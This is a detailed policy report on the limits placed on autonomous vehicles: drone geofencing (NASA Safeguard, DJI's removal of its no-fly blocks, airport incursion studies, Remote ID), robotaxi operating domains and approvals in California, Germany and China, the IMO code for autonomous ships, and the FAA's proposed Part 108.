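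Containment under SORA uses a different boundary, which the operator draws around its own flight whether or not a published zone lies nearby. The flight must end immediately if the drone crosses this boundary. Containment does not always require a geofence. At the low level, the operator may rely on a crew member who watches the drone's position and triggers a tested shutdown. A strong enough tether also works. A drone can therefore be well contained without storing a map of any zone, and storing a current map of every zone does not ensure that a drone can stop automatically.

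### Safeguard and the case for independence

Most commercial geofences run inside the autopilot and share its sensors, processor and operating system. If the autopilot freezes, the geofence will probably freeze too, just when the drone is most likely to stray. NASA's Safeguard avoids this by running on a separate unit with its own positioning equipment. NASA wanted the unit to be simple enough to certify at reasonable cost, so that it could limit a cheap autopilot that would be too expensive to certify.

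Safeguard adds two boundaries to each limit. It continually estimates how far the drone would travel if its power were cut, and places a "terminate" boundary that far inside the limit. The "warning" boundary is further in, at that distance multiplied by a number the operator chooses. If the drone would travel 12 metres and the multiplier is 1.5, the warning boundary is 18 metres inside the limit. Both boundaries move inward as the drone speeds up.

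The two signals usually travel on separate wires. The warning goes to the autopilot, which can then turn back. The terminate signal goes to a separate device that can cut the power or release a parachute without the autopilot.

Young and colleagues tested both signals at NASA's Langley Research Center. They flew a multirotor along a street at 8 m/s toward a junction they had marked as a keep-out zone. At the warning, the drone stopped and backed away. It approached twice more at lower speeds and got closer before each warning. In another test, the engineers simulated an autopilot failure so that the drone did not respond to the warning. The terminate signal made it land before it reached the zone. In a series of flights that deliberately crossed a boundary, Safeguard gave no false alarms and missed no violations.

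These tests show that the design works, but they provide little evidence of how often it would fail. To prepare for the competition, Geuther and colleagues flew Safeguard 48 times, for a total of four hours. Even four flawless hours would show with 95% confidence only that failures occur less than 0.75 times per hour, far from the one in 1,000 that containment requires. The checks on the software are stronger evidence, but they do not cover the hardware. In 2017 the developers still had to make the hardware more rugged and improve their allowance for wind.

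### How geofences fail

A geofence that otherwise works can fail if its map is out of date. If an operator loads a map on Monday and an authority closes an area on Tuesday, the drone will fly into it on Wednesday without a warning. A manufacturer could prevent the drone from taking off with an expired map, but this would also ground drones in places with no connection, perhaps including those searching for a missing person.

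Satellite positions can be missing or wrong. Buildings block and reflect the signals, and antenna placement also affects accuracy. Geuther and colleagues greatly reduced their position error by moving the antenna from a tray under the drone to the upper deck. In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020) pushed an aircraft around an enclosed yard by hand and found errors of up to 1.5 m/s in the speed its receiver reported. If an error that large continued in one direction for ten seconds, a position calculated from the speed would be 15 metres out, far more than the 3 metres in EASA's example. On a mission by one of the German Aerospace Center's uncrewed helicopters, the recorded path briefly crossed the fence several times, possibly because of such errors.

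False signals are more dangerous than missing ones because a drone that has lost its position can detect the problem and land. A drone that receives convincing false signals may calculate that it is inside its fence while it flies out. Xu (2018) combined satellite and motion-sensor data in *EU H2020 Gauss project. Geo-Fencing Software System*, for an EU project concerned with false signals and hijacking. Baumeister and colleagues likewise compared the satellite position with one calculated from an accelerometer and raised an alarm if the two disagreed. This helps for a while, but the accelerometer's errors build up.

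A geofencing system that is independent of the autopilot still has this weakness if both rely on satellites. Safeguard's designers therefore added a second source of position, a network of small transmitters on the ground, but it works only where someone has installed them.

Another weakness is that anyone who can change the autopilot's program may also be able to move or remove a fence inside it. A fence in a separate unit is harder to bypass, but an owner with physical access could still disconnect the unit, so geofences protect better against careless pilots than against determined ones.

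The response to a detected breach can also cause harm. Cutting the power may be sensible over an empty field, but a false alarm over a busy street could drop a working drone onto someone. But a geofence that only relies on the autopilot to turn the drone back cannot help if the autopilot or a motor has failed.

Finally, the software may enforce a fence around **the wrong area**. A surveyor may record a corner incorrectly, or an official may draw a circle around a site that is not round. If the fence is too small, the drone can enter the real site without a warning. If it is too large, it blocks legitimate flights, perhaps over nearby homes. Vagal and colleagues compared 1,309 computer-drawn fences in an English urban area and found that their method followed the sites more tightly than ordinary polygons, but people still had to check the results by hand. A mathematical proof of the crossing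 test would not reveal these errors, because they are in the coordinates the software receives.

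## What the record of drone geofencing shows

DJI blocked its drones from flying in restricted areas for more than a decade and then stopped, so its record should show how much difference a geofence makes. The change affected most drones flown in the US. DJI made more than 96% of the drones detected at 64 US sites in a recent FAA-funded study, according to DroneXL (2026).

### DJI's flight blocks and their removal

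DJI introduced its geofencing blocks voluntarily in 2013, when few drone rules existed. It began with airports and added zones in 2015 and 2016, after a drone crashed on the White House lawn, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in* (2025). Leswing (2015), in *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore*, linked one update to a week in which drones flew near airliners at New York's Kennedy airport three days in a row.

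In some of DJI's zones, the pilot only saw a warning. In others, the drone would not take off until the pilot unlocked the zone, and for some of these DJI first asked for proof of FAA authorisation. The zones were originally circles. AOPA, an association of US aircraft owners and pilots, found that the circles protected some areas too much and others too little. In 2018 DJI redrew the zones, using "bow ties" along runway approaches and polygons around other sensitive sites.

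DJI replaced the blocks with warnings in stages. It began in January 2024 with Britain and several EU countries, including Belgium, France and Germany. It added Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg in June, the remaining EU countries in January 2025, and the US on 13 January 2025. A pilot who enters a former no-fly zone now gets an alert and can carry on.

DJI (2025) said it stopped blocking flights in restricted zones because operators bear final responsibility for their flights, aviation authorities now publish their own maps of these zones, and Remote ID, which broadcasts a drone's identity, makes the rules easier to enforce. According to the defence website IDGA, the company denied that it was responding to US politics. AOPA's findings support the point about maps, since DJI had drawn some of its own zones badly. But DJI could have used the FAA's maps and still blocked flights.

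The FAA does not require manufacturers to geofence their drones. Engadget reports that the agency requires only a warning to operators about areas where flying is banned.

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, said there was substantial evidence that automatic geofencing had improved aviation safety. He expected the change to matter most among pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. A writer in Commercial UAV News described watching someone switch a drone on and off, apparently puzzled that the motors would not start in a restricted area. The delay gave police time to find the pilot before the drone took off.

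On 9 January 2025, a DJI drone weighing less than 250 grams damaged the wing of a firefighting plane over Los Angeles, where the FAA had closed the airspace. DJI did not remove its US geofencing blocks until four days later, so the drone may have lacked up-to-date zone data. Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* nevertheless presents the collision as an example of the danger of drones without geofences.

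### What sensors recorded around airports

In May 2018, Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, which led much of the fieldwork, installed an AeroScope, a receiver that detects only DJI drones, near Daytona Beach International Airport in Florida. In 13 days it detected 192 flights by 73 drones, according to AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports*. About 7% went above 400 feet, the usual US limit. Drones came within 0.5 nautical miles of a public airport and 0.35 nautical miles of a heliport. One was at 90 feet near a runway approach seconds after an aircraft had probably descended through that height. About half of the operating locations were in residential areas, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

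The FAA divides the airspace around airports into grid squares and sets a height for each, up to which it will readily approve drone flights. Of 177 flights inside the Daytona Beach grid, 38 exceeded their square's limit. The researchers did not establish how many had permission.

A later Embry-Riddle study, *Evaluating LAANC Compliance for sUAS in Controlled Airspace* (Wallace, 2020), compared detected drone flights with approvals from LAANC, the FAA's electronic approval system. Only 19 of 271 detected flights had approval for their time and place, and about a third flew too high, according to General Aviation News (2020). Three exceeded 1,500 feet.

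In the much larger Dallas-Fort Worth study, researchers recorded more than 481,000 flights by nearly 30,000 drones within about 30 miles of the airport over three years, according to SourceHere's *Ensuring Air Safety Amid Proliferation Of Drones*. Some flights were near approach paths and very close to heliports. *Three Case Studies on Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems Near Midair Collisions* (Wallace, Winter and colleagues, 2023) examined encounters in which a drone came within 500 feet of a piloted aircraft. The researchers found at least 24 in nearly 460,000 drone flights, according to AIN's *Embry-Riddle Study Examines Drone, Aircraft Close Calls* (2023). That is about one in 19,000 flights, or one every six weeks. The true number could be higher, because the sensor missed other manufacturers' drones.

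The FAA also funded a study by a group of universities, ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), which measured how close drones came to 43 aerodromes (36 heliports, six airports and one seaplane base). The team ran seven Remote ID receivers at four places in Indiana and one in Florida from November 2023 to November 2024. The researchers chose sites they could get access to and warned against applying the results to the whole country.

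Of 6,037 flights with altitude data, 22% exceeded 400 feet and 13% exceeded 500 feet. The share of position reports from above 500 feet was lower, at 8% to 10% depending on the analysis. Some of these flights may have been legal, since operators can obtain waivers and the rules allow greater heights near tall structures. Every flight within half a nautical mile of an aerodrome was near a heliport. Heliports are easy to overlook in a city, and pilots' planning charts often omit them.

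### Whether the fences would have stopped these flights

The researchers collected all of this data while DJI's blocks were in force. The flights they detected are weak evidence that the blocks did little, because a sensor mostly misses the flights that a fence prevents. At Daytona Beach, the researchers thought the fence may have kept two of the detected drones on the ground. Thousands of other people may have given up and gone elsewhere, and the data would not include them.

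The altitude figures give some evidence that a firm limit works. DJI's software had a default ceiling of 500 metres, or about 1,640 feet. In ASSURE's data, 51 flights peaked between 1,600 and 1,650 feet, compared with nine in the 50 feet below that band and one in the 50 feet above. Some pilots had evidently climbed until the software stopped them. More than 1,300 flights went above the 400-foot legal limit, where nothing forced pilots to stop. DJI's no-fly zones would not have prevented most of those flights, because they did not limit altitude outside the zones. Owners can find software online that removes the 500-metre ceiling.

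Geofencing did not prevent all drone flights near airports. The Daytona Beach researchers detected drones inside zones where DJI required proof of authorisation, and could not determine why the drones had been able to fly there. At Dallas-Fort Worth, most near misses happened within 1.5 miles of a runway. According to AOPA, the researchers recommended extending exclusion zones from about 1 mile to 3.5 miles. This recommendation suggests that some of the drones had been outside the existing zones.

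A geofence can also miss a landing site. In December 2023, police reported that a drone had hit a sightseeing helicopter carrying three passengers at about 200 feet in Daytona Beach. A geofence based on official heliport data would probably not have covered the makeshift landing area the helicopter was using beside a market.

Temporary zones were also a problem. In July 2024 the FAA closed the airspace over part of Indianapolis for a VIP visit, and two DJI drones flew there during the closure. The researchers suspected that one belonged to the police, but the other was in a poor position for security work.

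The best evidence for blocking flights comes from comparing zones. At Daytona Beach, researchers detected far fewer flights where DJI's restrictions were stricter, and concluded that warnings alone deterred few pilots. *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope* (Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues, 2019) reports the same conclusion from a study with 93 potential violations. The comparison only weakly favours blocks over warnings, because the strictest zones covered runways and their surroundings, where few people would try to fly a drone anyway.

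### Whether incursions rose after the removal

The ASSURE researchers predicted more incursions once the blocks were removed, but their data ended two months before the US change. No before-and-after study of the removal appears to have been published by December 2026. The closest work is a follow-on ASSURE project, *Analyze Drone Traffic*. Its first annual report, covering November 2024 to December 2025, found a significant share of flights above the FAA's grid limits, and DroneXL connected this with the loss of geofencing.

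Setting the two projects side by side shows why that connection is doubtful.

| | Before the removal | Mostly after it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote ID sensors | 7 at 5 places | 166 at 64 places |
| Flights above the grid limit | 43% at three airports | 58% |
| Activity above 500 feet | 13% of flights, 8–10% of position reports | 5.3% of operations |

After the removal, compliance with the grid limits got worse, but compliance measured by flights above 500 feet improved. The sensors were in different places, so local conditions could explain both changes. The share of flights above the grid limit ranged from 26% to 53% across the three airports in the earlier study alone. Other recent work has the same limitation. Johnson's *Small UAS Detection* found many flights above the grid limits near Fort Lauderdale's airport but did not compare them with earlier flights there.

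Growth in drone use would also raise the number of incursions. The FAA issued 9.2% more electronic approvals in the first 11 months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024. If incursions had risen by the same percentage, the average flight would have been no more likely to break the rules. The detection company Dedrone counted more than 12,600 drones in no-fly zones around US events in 2024, up 8% on 2023, according to Commercial UAV News (2025). DJI's US blocks were in force throughout 2023 and 2024. Dedrone's count may also rise when it adds sensors, just as Remote ID counts rise when more drones carry the equipment.

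Pilot reports are an even less reliable measure. The FAA receives more than 100 reports of drones near airports each month, according to ASIS International's *Drone Reports Near U.S. Airports Reflect Rising Issue for Critical Infrastructure* (2026). In June 2026 an airline pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet near Kennedy airport, but an inspection found no damage. Pilots can mistake other objects for drones, and they miss many real ones. Around the three airports where ASSURE checked the grid limits, the FAA had received 28 sighting reports in about ten years. The sensors detected 1,120 drone flights inside the same grids in roughly one year, and where flights were most common did not predict where sightings occurred.

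Europe offers a better test, because DJI removed the blocks on different dates in different countries. Researchers whose sensors were already running could check whether flights in former no-fly zones jumped in Belgium, France and Germany in early 2024 but not in countries that kept the blocks for another year. Growth in drone use would affect both groups, so a jump only where the blocks were removed would be good evidence that the removal caused it.

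### Remote ID as a replacement

Remote ID works like a number plate. A drone broadcasts its identity, its position and the position of its pilot or take-off point over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Many phones can receive the signal, but only the FAA can match it to a registered owner. The FAA can share the owner's details with the police. US rules have required Remote ID on most registered drones since September 2023, although the FAA did not begin enforcing them until March 2024.

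Many drones still lacked Remote ID a year later. In April 2025, owners had recorded Remote ID equipment for 50% of commercial registrations and 31% of recreational ones. The true figures are probably higher, because the ASSURE researchers believe registrations lag behind actual use. Hobbyists can turn Remote ID off on drones under 250 grams, but many evidently leave it on, since the model the researchers detected most often was a 249-gram DJI drone. Remote ID receivers can't detect drones that fly without broadcasting, so nobody can calculate compliance from receiver data alone.

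The signal also has a short range. Two-thirds of the messages came from within a mile of a receiver, though this partly reflects where people flew, and the researchers did not test reception with a drone at known distances. The receivers' supplier estimates a range of about 3 nautical miles in towns and 7 in the countryside. If a receiver had a reliable range of only one mile, an airport would need at least 25 to cover everything within five miles. At the supplier's estimate for towns, a handful would be enough. The United States has no unified network of receivers, so many broadcasts reach nobody who could act on them.

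Even when the police receive a signal, they have little time to act. About 38% of the flights in the study lasted less than five minutes. Remote ID would often identify the pilot only after the drone had landed, which would help with prosecution but not prevent a collision. The drone in the Los Angeles collision may not have been broadcasting, so the FBI had to look for the pilot by other means.

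Remote ID might deter people who know the rules and expect to be caught. People who do not know the rules now depend on DJI's warning, and the Florida studies suggest that many pilots keep flying after they see one. In 2018, the Embry-Riddle team proposed a compromise in which the FAA's approval system would issue a code to unlock the drone for an authorised flight. This would address much of DJI's case for removing the blocks, because the FAA would set the limits and pilots with permission could still fly.

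## Operating areas for driverless vehicles and ships

A driverless car's operational design domain (ODD) has to cover road conditions as well as a boundary on a map, because a car that handles a street well when it is dry may be unable to drive it safely when it is icy.

### What an ODD contains

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sets out a common way to describe operational design domains (ODDs). It arranges operating conditions in a hierarchy that includes static conditions, such as zones, road types, junctions and signs, and dynamic ones, such as weather, light, traffic and the data connection. The standard is mainly for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, since a Level 5 system could by definition drive anywhere.

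ISO also separates the ODD from the "target operational domain", the conditions a vehicle will meet where someone wants to use it. A hospital might want to run a shuttle between two buildings on a route that crosses tram tracks. If the shuttle wasn't designed to handle trams, the hospital must choose another route or the designers must extend the ODD.

A list of separate limits can overstate what a system can handle. A system may cope with motorways, darkness and heavy rain individually but not with all three at once, so a carefully written operational design domain (ODD) also excludes dangerous combinations.

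Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes the limits that California has approved for the company's robotaxis. Within the mapped area, the cars may use every type of road, from freeways to driveways, at any speed limit and at any hour. They may drive in rain and fog, but may not run driverless when snow or ice widely covers the road. A mountain road could therefore be on the map all year but outside the operational design domain for part of the winter.

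Waymo can also tighten the limits itself, for example by keeping cars off certain roads in bad weather. The approved ODD is an outer limit, so it does not show where the cars are currently running.

### What happens at the edge

A geographic boundary is the easiest limit for a driverless car to keep to, because the car's location is known before it sets off. The booking app can refuse a destination outside the area, and the route planner can leave out roads beyond it. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), requires the company to certify that it designed its vehicles to be incapable of driving themselves outside their operational design domain (ODD).

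Weather limits are harder to apply than fixed map boundaries because bad weather moves. The company must explain how it recognises weather bad enough to require a safe stop. Waymo's cars tend to slow down as fog thickens or rain increases, but ice may require them to leave the road. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 1.7 km in a minute. If its sensors first detect ice just after the last exit before a frozen bridge, it can no longer reroute. Forecasts and reports from other cars would have given it more time.

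A car that cannot reroute needs a fallback. The California DMV accepts several, including a takeover by a driver in the car or at a remote station. The system can also bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", which the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip should not continue. When Germany drafted rules on remote driving, it gave the example of a person taking over at the limit of the operating area, according to a text in the European Commission's Technical Regulation Information System. The passenger could then finish the trip if the connection held.

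A driverless car that stops in a traffic lane can be dangerous because the driver behind may not see it in time. California therefore asks companies to describe how a car whose driving system fails will move a safe distance from traffic, "to the extent practicable". San Diego's transit agency worried that Waymo's cars might stop on trolley tracks, and cited a December 2025 power outage in San Francisco as an example. A car near its operating limit therefore needs somewhere to pull over as well as room to brake.

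### Three ways to set the area

In California, the company declares the operational design domain (ODD) and the DMV decides whether to approve it. The state adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026. A company applying for its first deployment permit for ordinary cars must have driven at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads throughout the intended ODD. It must also describe its safety case, which the DMV may review with outside experts. The DMV approves the application if the information is complete and the department is satisfied that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

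The company needs a new approval before it enlarges the area, removes a restriction, raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, or adds a type of road, a vehicle model or different operating hours. For ordinary cars, it must submit an updated safety case and drive at least 25,000 autonomous test miles.

A fleet of 50 cars driving 100 miles a day each would finish the required 25,000 miles in five days. Those miles prove little about fatal crashes, since Kalra and Paddock calculated that such proof would take 11,000 times as many. They are useful because they expose the cars to unfamiliar junctions, signs and local driving habits. But the minimum is the same whether a company adds one suburb or half the state, so for a large expansion the DMV has to rely mostly on the safety case and any further information it requests.

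Heavy lorries face tighter rules. They may use only specified routes, and may take local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less only on a direct route between places such as depots and charging stations. Enlarging their operating area requires at least 250,000 test miles, of which up to 200,000 may be driven in other states or countries.

In California, a driverless vehicle company must give local authorities written notice of its operational design domain, the public roads it will use, the start date and the operating hours, but it does not need their consent.

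Germany approves driverless vehicles and their operating areas separately. Future Transport-News' *German government announces new regulations for autonomous vehicles* describes three steps: the Federal Motor Transport Authority grants the vehicle an operating permit, then another authority approves a defined operating area, and finally the vehicle is registered. The responsible state authority approves the area, according to CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*. The vehicle needs no driver on board, but a "technical supervisor" must monitor it and deactivate it if it gets into difficulty.

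An authority that knows the area may notice hazards that a national vehicle test would miss, such as a hedge that hides a school crossing. But every new area then needs a second procedure. AustriaTech's *Guideline for operational area approval in Germany published* (2024) reported that no area had yet received approval for regular service, partly because the process was so complex. Trials were much more common. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's slides, *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024), report 91 systems approved, apparently for trials, and another 31 applications in progress. The federal authority decides on trials itself after consulting local authorities about the area.

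All of these trials had used a safety driver, so state authorities had no experience of approving an area for regular service, according to Fischer and Hartmann's *Simulationsbasierte Absicherung und Betriebsbereichsgenehmigung von automatisierten Fahrzeugen anhand eines praktischen Beispiels*. In February 2026, the digital industry association Bitkom was still asking for simpler approvals and fewer duplicate checks in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten*. Bitkom's members would benefit from faster approvals, but the 2024 record supports its complaint.

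In China, a city first opens listed roads or zones to automated vehicles. Police and residents can then know where to expect them, and the city can begin with roads it considers easy. But the list does not account for differences between companies' cars. One car may be ready for a road the city has not opened, while another may struggle on a listed road, so the city or another authority still has to check each system against the roads it will use.

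California's approach is the quickest to extend over a large region, and it matches the operating area most closely to what one company's system can do. It also relies most on the company's own description of its system. Germany's and China's approaches give local knowledge more weight, but a company may need a separate decision for each city it wants to serve.

### How Waymo's area grew

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began charging for rides in California with a safety driver in the car. Its permit then covered San Francisco and parts of neighbouring Daly City, according to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The CPUC decides whether a company may charge passengers, so each expansion of the paid driverless service has needed approval from both agencies. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives most of the dates.

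| Area for driverless service | DMV approval | CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County | By December 2022 | 10 August 2023 |
| Parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 17 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 |
| The wider Bay Area, Sacramento and most of Southern California | 21 November 2025 | 14 August 2026 |

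Each time Waymo wanted to enlarge its operating area, it had to submit an amended application and satisfy the DMV that its cars posed no unreasonable risk. The DMV approved the largest expansion five months before it adopted the 25,000-mile minimum. Waymo says it completes its own "thorough validation process" before it starts driverless service in any new area.

The CPUC required a revised passenger safety plan for each approval. In 2026 it also asked how Waymo keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and protects riders during major disruptions. That request helps explain why the last approval took more than six months from Waymo's filing, compared with about six weeks in 2024 and eight in 2025.

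Local opposition did not change where the vehicles may operate. In 2024 the commission upheld its staff's approval after several objectors asked for a review. CPUC (2025) records no protests against the San José expansion. In 2026 San Diego's transit agency argued that cities and counties should have a say in whether the service comes to them. CPUC staff replied that road safety was the DMV's responsibility and that local control was a matter for the commission's general rulemaking. Waymo argued that the commission had already refused to give cities a veto, and that a veto would create a patchwork of local rules. That is a fair argument against a veto, but regulators could let a transit agency submit evidence about a particular track crossing without giving it the power to block the service.

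The approved area is now much larger than the area where people can order a ride. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) says the approved area covers the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California down to the Mexican border. After the CPUC's approval in August 2026, Waymo still had to set up depots and charging sites, according to eWeek's *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California*. With such a large approved area, Waymo can choose the order in which it opens cities without needing DMV approval for each one.

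### Ordering vehicles out of an emergency

Since 1 July 2026, police officers, firefighters, paramedics and emergency dispatchers in California have been able to close an area to driverless vehicles temporarily, for example when a building is on fire. They send the company an "emergency geofencing message" that identifies the place by an address, a junction, coordinates or any other customary description.

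The company then has two minutes to instruct its fleet. Vehicles inside the area must leave and no others may enter, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The official sets how long the closure lasts and can extend it. The duty applies to Level 4 and 5 vehicles with a weight rating below 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), so it covers robotaxis but not heavy lorries.

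The two-minute limit applies only to sending the instruction, and the rules set no deadline for emptying the area. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour covers about 1.3 km in two minutes, so it could enter the closed area before it receives the order. Fire engines or hoses may block a car already inside from leaving. Officials can allow for this by drawing a larger area, though that would strand more passengers.

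The company must therefore provide other ways to deal with a single car. It must answer its emergency telephone line within 30 seconds, and officials beside the car must be able to speak to remote staff just as quickly. Those staff must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

An order closing an area to robotaxis is a stronger tool than the temporary zones for drones, which often depend on the pilot having a current map. The robotaxi company is in constant contact with its fleet and is responsible for passing on the order, but the order can't reach the cars if that contact is lost. California requires driverless vehicles to have a backup communications network, and companies must explain what a car does if the link fails. A disaster that disables both networks could still prevent cars from receiving the order when officials most need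 them to leave.

### Operating limits for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first code for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) in May 2026. The code covers everything from crewed ships with some autonomous functions to ships with nobody on board.

The MASS Code sets limits at two levels. Each autonomous or remotely operated system has its own ODD, which might include a maximum wind speed or wave height. The ship as a whole has an "operational envelope", which combines the ODDs with the ship's capabilities, the area where it will sail, the traffic there and the division of work between people and machines. The area also depends on communications coverage, so a ship that relies on remote operators may have to stay within range of its data link.

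Each system should be able to detect whether it is within its operational design domain (ODD). If one system leaves its ODD, the ship need not stop. The code sets out what happens as the situation gets worse, as in this example of a small cargo ship with operators on shore.

| Condition | Meaning under the code | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded state | A system has left its ODD, but the ship is still within its envelope | Fog blinds the cameras, but the radar and the operators can still navigate safely |
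| Fallback state | The ship can no longer stay within its envelope and enters a state planned in advance | The radar fails too, so the ship holds its position away from traffic |
| Contingency plan | The ship has gone beyond the planned fallback | The engine stops and the ship drifts towards rocks, so the operators call for a tug |

A car can usually reduce its risk by stopping, but a ship without power drifts with the wind and current. Under the IMO's code, a ship may therefore need more than one independent fallback state available at any time, depending on its risk assessment. Designers should assess and be able to test these states beforehand. A ship that is outside its operating envelope and has not reached a fallback state is in an "unsafe state" under the code.

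The code also requires more human control than California's rules do for robotaxis. Every ship must have a human master, who may be on shore, with the means to intervene when necessary. The crew or remote operators should always be able to take over autonomous functions, with "ample time" and enough information to do so. In California, a remote assistant may give a robotaxi advice or a new task without being able to steer it.

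The country where a ship is registered, or an organisation it recognises, issues the ship's safety certificate, which comes with a description of the intended operation. If the owner changes that operation, the relevant part of the risk assessment has to be repeated. For tests before final approval, the country can issue a provisional certificate limited to a stated period and area. Other governments may require further safety measures in their own waters, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026).

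The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. It applies to cargo ships covered by SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, so it does not cover driverless passenger ferries. SOLAS's own requirements remain binding. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), the IMO planned to restart its working group in December 2026 to organise a period of gathering experience with the code. It expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032.

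## Conditions for commercial service

Regulators tend to require a further approval when a driverless taxi company starts charging fares, even though charging does not make a taxi more likely to crash. They do so mainly because paid services grow. Free trips lose money, so a company has a reason to keep its fleet small until it can earn money on each trip and gain from adding vehicles.

SORA's target limits deaths per flight hour, so the total can rise with the fleet. A company that only just met the target with 100 drones, each flying eight hours a day, would kill about one person every three and a half years. With 5,000 drones, it would kill about 15 people a year. A bad software update could also affect the whole fleet at once.

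Customers also can't easily judge the risk. A taxi passenger may notice that the driver is drunk, but a passenger in a pilotless aircraft can't check its motors or software. US law requires the FAA to investigate an airline or other air carrier, and to find it properly equipped and "able to operate safely", before issuing it an operating certificate.

### The FAA's proposed Part 108

Drone deliveries in the United States currently come under the same air carrier rules, Part 135. Seven drone operators hold a Part 135 certificate, according to the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026). Companies that fly drones beyond the pilot's sight for other purposes, such as inspecting power lines, usually need a waiver from the small-drone rules, Part 107. The FAA had approved more than 1,000 of these waivers by December 2025, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report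 by GAO, Congress's audit office.

Part 108, which the FAA proposed on 7 August 2025, would replace most of this case-by-case work with standing rules for flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). It would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds (600 kg) flying no higher than 400 feet and no faster than 87 knots (about 160 km/h). They would not be allowed to carry people.

As of early December 2026, Part 108 is still a proposal. The FAA sent a final version to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*) but has not made the text public. Congress had given the agency until 7 December to issue the rule (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA missed that deadline, and the rule was still under review on 8 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The final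 version may differ from the proposal described here.

Under the proposal's two tiers, smaller operations would need a permit, which the FAA could issue promptly, while larger or riskier ones would need a certificate, which involves a more thorough review. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) lists the limits for permit holders.

| Use | Maximum weight | Active aircraft | Densest area allowed |
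|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 55 lb (25 kg) | 100 | Category 3 |
| Aerial surveying | 110 lb (50 kg) | 25 | Category 3 |
| Civic work under a government contract | 110 lb (50 kg) | 25 | Category 3 |
| Agriculture | 1,320 lb (600 kg) | 10 | Category 1 |
| Demonstrations | 110 lb (50 kg) | 50 | Category 2 |
| Training | 1,320 lb (600 kg) | 10 | Category 1 |
| Flight testing | 1,320 lb (600 kg) | No limit | Category 1 |
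| Recreation | 55 lb (25 kg) | 1 | Category 3 |

The population categories run from 1, for remote areas, to 5, for the centres of major cities. Category 3 includes suburbs, and the FAA expects permit holders to deliver mostly to housing developments and single-family homes, according to Supply Chain Dive. A company with a certificate could deliver in all five categories, using drones of up to 110 pounds. Neither a permit nor a certificate would allow flights over large open-air gatherings.

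Under Part 108, recreational flyers would need a permit too, so the need for approval does not depend on payment alone. The limits depend on the use, with heavier aircraft restricted to less populated areas. A farmer could fly a 600 kg sprayer, but only over nearly empty land. The FAA would not issue certificates for the last four uses in the table, so those operators could not exceed the limits by accepting more oversight.

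The fleet caps apply to each company, so ten permit holders with 100 drones each could expose a suburb to as much risk as one company with 1,000. The caps therefore limit the harm from one company's bad training or maintenance. They do less to limit the harm from a design fault, since all ten companies might buy the same model. To limit the total risk to a neighbourhood, the FAA would have to cap the flights over it. It would have some of the information needed to do this, because each operator would have to state its area's boundaries and its approximate number of daily flights before the FAA approved the area.

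### The company in place of the pilot

The FAA tests and certifies individual pilots under Part 107, but under Part 108 it would hold the company responsible. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, an operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, while flight coordinators would oversee flights and intervene if necessary. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate. The company would train them, and the Transportation Security Administration would check their backgrounds. A certificate holder would also need a safety management system and a training programme that the FAA had accepted.

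Holding the company responsible, instead of a licensed pilot, suits an operation in which software does the flying and one person watches many drones. If a coordinator misses an alarm at the end of a 14-hour shift, the main question is why the company scheduled that shift. But a licensed pilot has a personal reason to refuse an unsafe flight, because the FAA can revoke the licence. An unlicensed coordinator may find it harder to say no to an employer.

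The arrangement also depends on inspectors who can audit companies well. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, expresses doubt that the FAA is ready for this. It notes that the proposal gives little guidance on maintenance standards comparable to those for the repair stations that service crewed aircraft.

### Airworthiness acceptance

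Part 108 would not require a type certificate. Industry bodies would write technical standards, and the FAA would decide which ones to accept. The manufacturer would test its drone against those standards, set its operating limits and send the FAA a declaration of compliance. If the FAA accepted the declaration, companies could use the drone under Part 108. The manufacturer would also have to supply maintenance instructions, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* (2025), and keep its test data and safety records after the sale.

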